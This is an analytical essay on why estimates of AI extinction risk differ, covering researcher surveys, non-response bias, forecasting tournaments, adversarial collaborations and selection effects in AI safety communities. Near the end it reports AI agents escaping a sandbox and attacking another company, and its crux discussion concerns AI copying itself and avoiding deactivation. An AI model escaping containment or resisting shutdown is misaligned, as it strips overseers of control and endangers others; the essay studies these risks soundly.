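Karanam's answer to the question in the title is "Our survey suggests not". This and the 2023 survey, where the typical researcher gave extinction or disempowerment a 5 percent chance, can both be true, because the 3.4 percent is the share of people who named extinction as their main worry, rather than a probability. Even if everyone in a group gave extinction a 5 percent chance, none of them would name it as their main worry if they all worried more about something more likely or closer.

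Asking people what worries them most is a poor way to find out how likely they think a particular risk is. For example, homeowners might say they worry most about the mortgage or the damp, and few would mention fire. Most would still say that a fire is possible, and would pay for insurance against it.

The wording of the open question also lowers the count for existential risk, because the word "most" encourages people to give a single answer. The team could count an answer under several headings (the shares in the full table add up to about 137 percent), but someone who worries about eight things will usually write down one or two. Some people who fear a catastrophe may also have been counted in other rows. "Alignment and control" includes the worry that people will hand important decisions to AI without knowing whether it shares our interests. Adding that row to existential risk gives at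 most 7.4 percent, so even on a generous count, extinction is the main worry of only a small minority.

The same problems trouble researchers most in both surveys. Grace and colleagues showed 1,345 respondents eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by large-scale manipulation of public opinion at 79 percent. These percentages are much higher than those in Karanam's table because respondents could rate any number of scenarios as serious.

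Karanam is right that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with human extinction, and a journalist who has read only the extinction figures could easily think otherwise. But answers to the open question can't show that researchers consider the risk negligible, because the question didn't require them to estimate it.

### The charge of slanted questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that required respondents to assume machines will one day outperform humans at every task, because some researchers doubt they will. He would rather researchers assess each risk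 carefully than poll people for their guesses.

The question with five outcomes included the assumption Dietterich disliked, that human-level AI will exist. Researchers who think it is impossible had to imagine it anyway, and a reader could easily mistake the result for a forecast of what will happen. But the three extinction questions don't make that assumption. Respondents who thought dangerous AI would never exist could answer 0, and the median answers to the three questions were still 5 to 10 percent.

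Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it asked about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. His criticism of the general question is fair, but a more specific question would not necessarily have produced lower estimates, since the one version that named a mechanism, though only in broad terms, drew the highest.

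Other critics pointed to the surveys' funding. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, both of which have supported work on existential risk from AI. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI causing extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. In a longer defense published by AI Impacts in October 2025, Grace argues that the team has little reason to please anyone because money for this kind of work is easy to find. She also argues that much of the surveys' funding went to paying respondents, which makes the sample less biased.

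Funding could more easily influence which questions a team asks than how 2,778 people answer them. A group with different interests might have asked more about discrimination or labor rights and nothing about extinction. The choice of questions affects what the public hears about, even if every answer is honest. But it is not a reason to think researchers who said 5 percent meant something else.

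### Who answers

Dietterich's refusal also raises the problem of non-response bias. Eighty-five percent of the people invited did not respond. If skeptics were less likely to respond than worried people, the results exaggerate the level of concern.

We can calculate how much response bias it would take to change the survey's result. Suppose we call researchers concerned if they would give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, as 58 percent of respondents did. If concerned researchers make up a share *s* of everyone contacted, and the overall response rate was 15 percent, then their response rate was 0.15 × 0.58 ÷ *s*.

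| Concerned share of everyone contacted | Response rate of the concerned | Response rate of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 15% | 15% |
| 50% | 17% | 13% |
| 40% | 22% | 11% |
| 25% | 35% | 8% |
| 10% | 87% | 7% |

If 17 percent of concerned researchers responded, compared with 13 percent of the others, then only half of all researchers would be concerned. Any larger gap would put the true median below 5 percent, so a fairly small difference in response rates could change the exact figure. But for only 10 percent of researchers to be concerned, nearly all the concerned researchers would have had to respond, and hardly any of the others.

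AI Impacts has decent evidence against a difference that large. Few people could have known from the invitation that the survey would cover extinction. Skeptics who disliked the topic would presumably have quit on reaching it, but 95 percent of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Only 10.3 percent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of superhuman machines, so committed safety researchers can't have made up much of the sample. As described earlier, people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else.

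Some people decline surveys because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined the survey say why, and two of the twelve who replied gave reasons like this, such as not wanting to help campaigns to slow AI down. Grace mentions that 10 percent of non-respondents might have refused because of their opinions, though she thinks that figure is too high. If 10 percent did, none of them were concerned, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the concerned share would fall from 58 to about 53 percent and the median would still be 5 percent.

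Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, also ignored her invitation, because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that busy senior people are missing from the results. Grace and colleagues found that people with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average researcher, and people in industry were 61 percent as likely. However, academics and industry researchers gave the same median of 5 percent for extinction, so more responses from industry would probably not have changed the result much. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave a higher median, 10 percent, and people in Asia were also less likely than average to respond, which would make the survey understate concern.

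Mitchell also pointed out that the six venues did not include the main AI ethics conferences, so the survey left out many of the people who study the harm AI already does. These researchers might have given lower estimates of extinction risk. Even a 100% response rate would not fix this, because the team never invited them.

The University College London survey suffers more from the same weakness. AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at 4 percent and says the UCL team threw out about a fifth of the completed surveys. Grace is comparing a competitor's work with her own, but a rate that low leaves more room for bias. The bias could run in either direction, since an invitation to say what worries you may appeal both to people who fear extinction and to people who are tired of hearing about it.

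All of these extinction estimates are from 2023, so newer figures would help. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but has apparently still not published the results, which its defense described as "coming soon". In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a different survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 35 percent of respondents preferred slower AI progress and 38 percent preferred faster. Researchers may well have become more worried since then, but some of the change could come from the wording, because the 2023 question was about AI progress in general and did not offer stopping as an option.

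## Different ways of reasoning about an unprecedented event

Two people can answer the same carefully worded question, know the same arguments and still give very different estimates, because they disagree about which kinds of evidence deserve weight. AI has never wiped out a civilization, so there is no historical rate to consult. One person might start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and want strong evidence before expecting something very different. Another might start from an argument about what a more intelligent rival would do, and treat history as a poor guide to something so new.

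In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people cannot disagree about a probability if they have the same priors (the probabilities they would give before seeing any evidence) and openly know each other's estimates. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a philosophy paper, calls the assumption of identical priors problematic. Different priors matter less as evidence accumulates, but there is very little evidence about AI catastrophe.

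### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and specialists in threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The 169 participants had incentives to argue persuasively as well as to forecast accurately.

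The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for the median superforecaster. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, their estimates were 12 and 2.13 percent. Experts also worried more than superforecasters about nuclear and biological threats, but the gap was widest for AI. In four months of discussion, neither side materially changed the other's views, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

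Some readers attributed the tournament's result to its participants. Scott Alexander suggested that many of them had not encountered the arguments before, and that some of the "AI experts" might make robot arms. One participant noticed that comments and messages dwindled as the tournament went on. A defender of the familiarity explanation could reasonably discount the result for either reason.

### Eight weeks of argument

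The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and much more discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

The team recruited 11 skeptics, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament, and 11 concerned participants, whom it expected to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and only two were domain experts, so the results are better evidence about generalist forecasters than about skeptical AI researchers like LeCun. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew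 AI well. The team began looking for them by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

The skeptics prepared by reading a series of essays about AI by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts. Both groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for events that might change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31.

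The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which AI takes permanent control but lets billions of people live did not count.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
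|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the skeptics' arguments don't seem to have been the main reason. Three of the six said they lowered theirs because of how governments and the public responded to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Another moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that people survive. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one changed an estimate to correct a typo.

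People in other adversarial collaborations also tend to keep their theories. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of the scholars surveyed reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. Those scholars could run experiments together, while the 22 people arguing about AI had only each other's reasoning and the news as new material.

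### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lack of agreement. The two sides might have misunderstood each other, expected different things to happen by 2030, expected different things in the long run, or disagreed more deeply about how the world works and how to reason about it.

Misunderstanding seems unlikely to be the main cause. At the end, participants listed the best three arguments for each side, and each group's summary of its opponents' case mostly matched what the opponents had written. The concerned participants knew that skeptics think killing everyone is hard and that the case for doom has little direct evidence. The skeptics could explain instrumental convergence and why companies might cut corners on safety. This counts against the familiarity explanation, since these skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project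 and moved by 0.02 percentage points.

The skeptics' version of the concerned side's case did leave out one important argument, as a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed. One of the skeptics' favorite arguments is that many things would have to go wrong. A concerned participant had written that human survival would itself require many things to go right, which is the concerned side's answer. People may be able to list an opponent's arguments without seeing how they fit together, and Rosenberg and colleagues accept that a deeper understanding might take longer.

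### How to measure a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of the larger dispute. The team and participants proposed about 250 cruxes, most of which would have an answer by 2030. The participants then made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent longer on four.

The best crux for bringing the sides together concerned METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Participants estimated the chance that, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. They also estimated how likely existential catastrophe would be if this happened. The team calculated the probability of catastrophe they should give if it did not.

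Two participants, who appear under the aliases Blake (a skeptic) and Yael (concerned), show how this works.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| P(doom) now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| P(doom) if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| P(doom) if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A person's current estimate has to equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. For Yael:

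0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% ≈ 22.9%

A crux's value to one person is how much they expect the answer to change their estimate. Yael's estimate has a 31.5 percent chance of rising by 7.6 points and a 68.5 percent chance of falling by 3.5, so the average change, in either direction, is about 4.8 points. Blake's is less than a hundredth of a point.

The value of the crux to the pair is how much closer they can expect to end up. Rosenberg and colleagues combine Blake's and Yael's forecasts about METR into a single probability of about 22.2 percent, by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The expected gap is then:

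0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

That is about one point less than the current gap. The published figure is slightly higher, at 1.2 of the 22.7 points, apparently because the team measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale. The team used that scale because a change from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often means more than a change from 15 to 18 percent.

If METR found the abilities, Yael would become more worried and Blake's view would barely change, so their disagreement would grow. They can expect to disagree less only because both think METR probably won't find the abilities, a result that would somewhat reassure Yael.

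### Why no crux closed the gap

An ideal crux would be an event that both sides agree would be very dangerous but only one side expects. Once they knew whether it had happened, they would agree about the risk. The METR question falls well short of this because the two sides disagree both about how likely a positive answer is and about how dangerous it would be. The median skeptic gave a positive answer a 1 percent chance, compared with 25 percent for the median concerned participant. If the answer were positive, their P(doom) estimates would also be 1 percent and 25 percent.

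Skeptics with very low estimates also can't expect to change them much. Someone who puts doom at 0.1 percent can't consistently think there is more than a 10 percent chance of later putting it above 1 percent, because the average of their possible later estimates would then exceed 0.1 percent. The median skeptic would raise an estimate of 0.1 percent tenfold if METR found those abilities, but thinks METR almost certainly won't find them.

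On other questions, the two groups responded differently to the same evidence. Both gave a 5 percent chance that by 2030 there would be a solution to the alignment problem that worked in theory and convinced most people who had thought about it carefully. Such a solution would cut the median concerned participant's estimate to 2 percent but leave the median skeptic's unchanged. This is probably the study's clearest sign of how differently the groups treat theory, although the concerned side would have chosen the panel that judged the solution, and some skeptics may not have trusted it.

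Each group's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster's estimate of AI extinction would rise to 5 percent. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, would halve their estimates. The concerned group would go down to 6 percent if the researchers did so, but seven of the nine skeptics who considered this possibility would not move at all. "They seem to think very differently to me," one of the seven wrote. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants are more likely to take a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of good new evidence than to simply copy their peers.

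Participants disagreed, even within their own groups, about what rapid economic growth would mean. Ten of the 22 said growth above 15 percent in a single year before 2070 would make them more worried about AI, eight said it would make them less worried, and four said it would make no difference. One concerned participant reasoned that such growth would require people to have learned to control powerful AI. Others thought it would be a sign of how powerful AI had become.

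These results don't prove that expectations about the next few years are unimportant. The team asked about one event at a time, so it can't say how people would respond if several surprising things happened together, and better questions may exist. People who expect AI to be dangerous may also imagine a more alarming version of the same event. One skeptic, given the METR question, imagined a system that barely had the three abilities and never harmed anyone.

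### Agreement over a thousand years

Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The skeptics gave this a median probability of 90 percent and the concerned group 88 percent. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The skeptics' median estimate was 2450, with three of them answering "never", and the concerned group's was 2045.

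The skeptics gave several reasons for this long delay. Some important tasks might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots might improve much more slowly than software. People might also choose not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic put the chance of this by 2100 at about 20 percent, compared with 4 percent for the median concerned participant. Some skeptics expected AI to remain more of a tool than an agent.

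The groups looked much closer when the team included a wider range of bad outcomes and a longer period. The wider range covered cases where AI or its misuse caused extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When a bad outcome happens | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
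| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The skeptics' first three numbers add up to almost 40, because medians from separate questions need not add up to the median for the whole.)

Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about timing. The concerned group thinks the danger will mostly be over by 2100, whether or not disaster strikes, while the skeptics expect most of it later. The typical skeptic in this study put the risk by 2100 at 0.12 percent, but thought there was a 30 percent chance that AI would eventually go badly wrong.

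The groups agree less than the bottom row suggests, because a person who fears extinction and a person who fears widespread misery can give the same answer to a question that covers both. For the period before 2100, the wider list shrinks the ratio between the groups' estimates from about 170 to about 5, but the gap grows from 20 to 27 percentage points. Very few people have experience forecasting events in the year 2900, and many participants said they had little confidence in such distant predictions.

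### Slow change and extinct species

The skeptics often started by assuming that change is slow. They pointed out that people keep using old technology long after something better arrives, and that detailed predictions usually turn out wrong. One compared the concerned group's scenarios to fears about the Y2K bug. People who reason this way look for a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before, and humanity has survived every new technology so far.

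The concerned group had a different precedent in mind. When humans spread around the world, they wiped out many less intelligent species, including large mammals on most continents. If AI becomes much more intelligent than people, people could be in the position of those mammals. This is also an argument from a base rate, and one concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species died out once humans appeared. Blake thought the comparison favored the skeptics, since nobody has ever tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. (A concerned participant could answer that humans drove most of those species to extinction without setting out to.)

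Both sides accept that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagree about which claim is extraordinary. Skeptics think it is the claim that humans, after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, will be gone by 2100, while many in the concerned group think it is the claim that humans will go on living safely alongside something much smarter than they are.

The skeptics also multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for extinction, while the concerned group multiplies the probabilities of the steps needed for survival. Suppose extinction requires five things to go wrong, and each has a 25 percent chance if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of extinction is then 0.25⁵, or about 0.1 percent, which was the skeptics' original median. If survival instead requires five things to go right, each with a 95 percent chance, the probability that all five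 do is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. That leaves a 23 percent chance of disaster, close to the concerned group's original median of 25 percent.

Those numbers are invented, but participants did reason in these two ways. One participant called the skeptics' method "default-success" and the concerned group's "default-failure". Each method has a weakness. A chain of five steps covers only one route to extinction, and every other route adds to the total risk. With a list of things that must go right, every failure counts as fatal, although people might recover from some.

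Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described a related split among researchers in his 2022 blog series *More Is Different for AI*. Those who take what he calls the engineering approach study existing AI systems and work on problems that are already visible or seem likely to grow. Those who take the philosophy approach think about extremely capable systems and use thought experiments that may not resemble anything that exists today. Each camp tends to regard the other's work as misguided.

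Steinhardt came to think that machine learning researchers underrate the philosophy approach. Making a system larger can give it abilities that smaller versions lacked, so someone who only extends current trends will miss some future developments. But he also thinks that people who prefer the philosophy approach underestimate how much can be learned about future systems from experiments on current ones. His contrast between the two approaches helps explain how two people with the same technical training can disagree, which Rosenberg and colleagues' evidence on superforecasters can't show.

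Worldview is the least certain of Rosenberg and colleagues' four explanations. They inferred it from what people wrote and from how much of the gap the other three left unexplained, but did not measure it directly.

### Who has to prove what

One reader who commented on the institute's summary suggested that the concerned group might use long theoretical arguments because the burden of proof falls on them, rather than because they like such arguments in general. Nobody has ever built an AGI or a technology that could kill everyone, so skeptics can point to history. Anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, and the explanation will usually have several steps.

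Another commenter accepted this explanation but thought it didn't help the concerned group much, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, regardless of why people have to make them. The commenter considered it a strong sign that such an argument isn't good enough if it fails to persuade intelligent people with a good record of prediction. The commenter also suspected the concerned group of bias, since people who work on AI safety would be among the most important in history if they turned out to be right.

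The concerned side can reply that the burden of proof is a rule for courts and debates and has no effect on what actually happens. A court presumes innocence because it considers a wrongful conviction worse than a wrongful acquittal. In engineering, the presumption is often reversed, and the people who build a bridge have to show that it will stand. A company that wants to build something smarter than its staff could fairly face the same demand. But who should have to prove their case depends partly on which mistake would be worse, so assigning the burden of proof doesn't establish how probable a catastrophe is.

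Researchers could test for bias by looking at how the same people reason about other subjects. A commenter pointed out that if the concerned group trusts long arguments about AI but not about subjects such as economics or foreign policy, it may be making an exception for an idea it is attached to. Trusting long arguments on all these subjects would at least be consistent. Rosenberg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

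### Whether one number is enough

Some critics think it is a mistake to ask for a probability at all. Narayanan and Kapoor argued this in a 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*. An insurer can calculate the chance of a car accident from millions of past drivers, and a physicist can sometimes calculate a probability from a well-tested theory. AI catastrophe has no comparable set of past cases and no such theory, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgment. The "1 in X" experiment showed how much the format of a question can change their estimates. No one can check whether a forecaster is good at estimating tiny probabilities of events that have never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones.

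A milder criticism is that a single number hides how much a person doesn't know. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden.

- You know that one side of six has a star, so the evidence supports a star to the extent of 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
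- You know that two sides are blank, so up to four could have stars. The evidence allows a star to the extent of 4/6, which Lohn calls Plausibility.
- If you assume that the hidden sides are like the ones you have seen, the probability of a star is 1/3.

The probability could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6 only because three sides are hidden, and your estimate depends on what you assume about them. Someone who thinks each hidden side is as likely to have a star as not would expect 1.5 more stars and say 2.5/6, or about 42 percent. Two people who have seen the same sides can therefore give different probabilities without either making a mistake.

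Lohn applies this to Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups. He divides a person's opinion into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which add up to 1. He then leaves out the ignorance and calculates the probability of catastrophe by dividing the first certainty by the sum of the two. The groups can therefore see equally strong evidence for doom and still give estimates that differ by a factor of 250.

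| | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

In this example, the skeptics think they have good evidence that AI will not destroy humanity, while the concerned group thinks hardly anyone knows anything. Lohn does not claim the participants believed this. He thinks the concerned group probably saw stronger evidence for catastrophe, but nobody asked the questions that would show how much stronger.

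His method has its own problems. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, Lohn's combined Belief in catastrophe is 32 percent. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the most common rule for combining them gives about 4 percent. Lohn acknowledges that different rules can produce strange and varied results, and that estimates of Belief might be no more accurate than ordinary probabilities. He advises policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

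The usual reply to all these critics is that people can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karger argued that decision-makers already rely on implicit forecasts, and that his team wanted to make them explicit, even though both the experts and the superforecasters might be wrong. A government acts as if the risk is close to zero when it spends nothing on preparing for AI catastrophe, and as if it is fairly high when it bans further development.

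That reply is right, but a decision usually implies only a rough range of probabilities, since many different ones could justify the same safety test. One of the skeptics in the 2023 project thought that a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity called for the same response as a 25 percent chance, because both were far too high. For that person, at least, most of the disagreement between the groups would make no difference to policy.

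### What has happened since

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more than the experts did. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. Four concerned AI's scores on well-known tests and its performance in the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

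| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and experts in 2030. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of more recent forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found a similar pattern. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts were closer but still underestimated progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

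The tournament gives little reason to think the experts are also right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Participants who made better short-range forecasts were no more or less worried about AI, or any of the other long-term risks, than those who made worse ones.

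The full record is somewhat encouraging for the skeptics. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. Both groups expected green hydrogen to become cheap much faster than it did. The assumption of slow change worked well in general but failed badly on AI, so each side can find support for its way of reasoning.

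Faster progress would not have changed many minds about doom, if the 2023 participants predicted their own reactions correctly. The median skeptic's estimate would have been 0.12 percent if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030 and 0.10 percent if it did not. The skeptics said they wanted evidence of dangerous behavior in the real world.

Some evidence of that kind has since appeared. In July 2026, agents escaped from OpenAI's sandbox and attacked another company, which is roughly what the skeptics had doubted would happen by 2030. The skeptics had given a 5 percent chance that a developer would shut down an expensive AI system after it sought power, and the team's list of what would count as seeking power included hacking and getting around restrictions. But the incident does not clearly meet the conditions of that question or the METR question, which required three separate abilities.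 LeCun's reaction also shows that a skeptic could remain unconvinced after the event.

Nobody seems to have published a new poll of the 11 skeptics, so it is not known whether their estimates have changed. Their forecasts suggest that any change could be hard to notice. The median skeptic expected to move to 0.2 percent if a developer had to shut down a power-seeking system, and to only 1 percent if the METR question had a positive answer. A skeptic could update exactly as they predicted in 2023 and still be much less worried than anyone in the concerned group.

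The best recent evidence is about timelines. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Superforecasters, who had expected slower progress than experts in 2022, also gave a slightly earlier date for AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, 2047 compared with the experts' 2050.

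That may not mean the same superforecasters changed their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* warns that a group's forecast can shift simply because different people are answering, and tracks named individuals instead. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, moved their expected dates for AGI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. People on the concerned side do revise their views as evidence comes in, at least about when AGI will arrive.

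## Professional communities, selection and incentives

In the 2023 collaboration between skeptics and concerned experts, each group expected to learn the most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. Researchers' choice of colleagues therefore matters. They choose a field partly because of what they already believe, and then meet most of the colleagues whose opinions they trust through that field.

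### How belief and membership reinforce each other

A computer science student who comes to think that AI might kill everyone is more likely than her classmates to apply for a fellowship in AI safety. If she gets in, she spends her days with people who share her worry, reads what they recommend, and often hears the reply to an objection before she meets anyone who believes the objection. Colleagues who stop worrying have less reason to stay. A few years later, she may be one of the AI safety experts surveyed about how likely catastrophe is, and her estimate will be reported as part of expert opinion.

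Recruitment can strengthen this effect, because people who recruit others like themselves will also tend to recruit people who already agree with them. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and its members came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers. The LessWrong essay *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game* describes a "classic EA pyramid scheme argument", in which a newcomer can double their impact by bringing in "two other people like me". It objects that if everyone recruited, nobody would do the research.

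The same process favors low estimates in communities where people consider the subject unserious. A student who thinks extinction is science fiction might go into computer vision, where her supervisor never mentions it and a colleague who does may look foolish. If someone in her lab becomes seriously worried and leaves for a safety organization, the lab loses its only dissenter. The low estimates of those who remain then look like the judgment of people who understand the technology.

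Selection probably affects AI research as a whole, since people who expect AI to be bad for the world rarely make a career of building it. In an interview with Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center discussed surveys that found a "night and day" gap between the American public's anxiety about AI and AI experts' optimism. The experts may be more optimistic because they know more, or because optimists are more likely to become AI experts.

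### Fifty-nine safety leaders

In February 2026, the organizers of a private summit on existential risk asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine of them, mostly leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related work, agreed to let the organizers publish their answers. The median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. The lowest answer was 5 percent, which was also the median among AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

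The questions in the two surveys differed slightly. The summit question covered extinction from any cause, including nuclear war and natural pandemics, while AI Impacts asked only about AI. Some of the leaders also thought that humans could lose control permanently without the future being bad. The AI researchers had answered more than two years earlier. But even with identical questions, selection alone could produce a gap this large. In the invented example below, 1,000 AI researchers decide whether to work on safety, and those who are more worried are more likely to do so.

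| P(doom) | Researchers | Share who join AI safety | Number who join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 1% | 6 |
| 25% | 250 | 4% | 10 |
| 50% | 150 | 10% | 15 |

In the example, the 1,000 researchers have a median P(doom) of 5 percent and a mean of about 17 percent. The 31 who join AI safety have a median of 25 percent and a mean of 33 percent. Nobody learned anything or changed their mind, and the numbers would be the same whether the true risk was 1 percent or 60 percent. The gap between the two groups therefore can't show which group is right.

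It also can't show that the safety leaders are wrong, since they may have joined the field because they noticed something their colleagues missed. Philosophy has a similar puzzle. In a 2009 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 15 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned toward belief in God, compared with over 70 percent of specialists in the philosophy of religion. The specialists know the arguments best, but believers are also more likely to specialize in the subject.

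One critic of the summit survey complained that the organizers had invited people partly for their views, pointed them to memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then presented their answers as the views of the field's leaders. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that their views varied widely.

The numbers support the organizer's last point. The middle half of the leaders' answers ran from 14 to 50 percent, a span of 36 points, compared with 19 points among AI researchers on one version of the extinction question. Selection could explain why no leader said 1 percent, but not why about a quarter of them said 14 percent or less while nine said 70 percent or more.

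### Borrowed opinions

Members of a close community also shift their estimates toward each other's. Suppose four colleagues privately put the risk at 10, 20, 30 and 60 percent, an average of 30. Each then moves halfway toward the average out of respect for the others, and they report 20, 25, 30 and 45. The average is still 30, but the range has shrunk from 50 points to 25. An outsider would see more agreement, although nobody has any new evidence.

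Researchers know about this problem. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked safety researchers to answer from their own picture of the world rather than defer to others, and also asked what mistakes their community had made. Most surveys, including the one at the summit, collect only each person's estimate, so nobody can tell how much of it that person worked out alone.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examine where shared opinions of this kind come from. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of deciding what counts as knowledge. Ahmed's team describes how ideas about effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety drew several communities together, and studies four ways the combined community develops and passes on its ideas: career advice and online forums, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize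 competitions. According to an abstract from Princeton CITP, a technology policy center where Ahmed presented the work, members are spread across technology companies, universities and policy organizations, which ensures that their ideas keep reaching the wider debate.

These activities can influence each other. For example, a forecast on a forum could persuade a foundation to fund a prize, the winning essay could cite the forecast, and a research paper could cite the essay. A reader who found the forecast, the essay and the paper might count them as three separate pieces of evidence, even though the essay and the paper both depend on the forecast.

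*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Ahmed's study to warn of a monoculture, in which a small group with outsized influence on policy relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes that researchers publish enough of their work for outsiders to check it. The notes to a podcast with Ahmed, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, are much harsher, describing a community "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency" and tracing much of its outlook to American hostility toward China.

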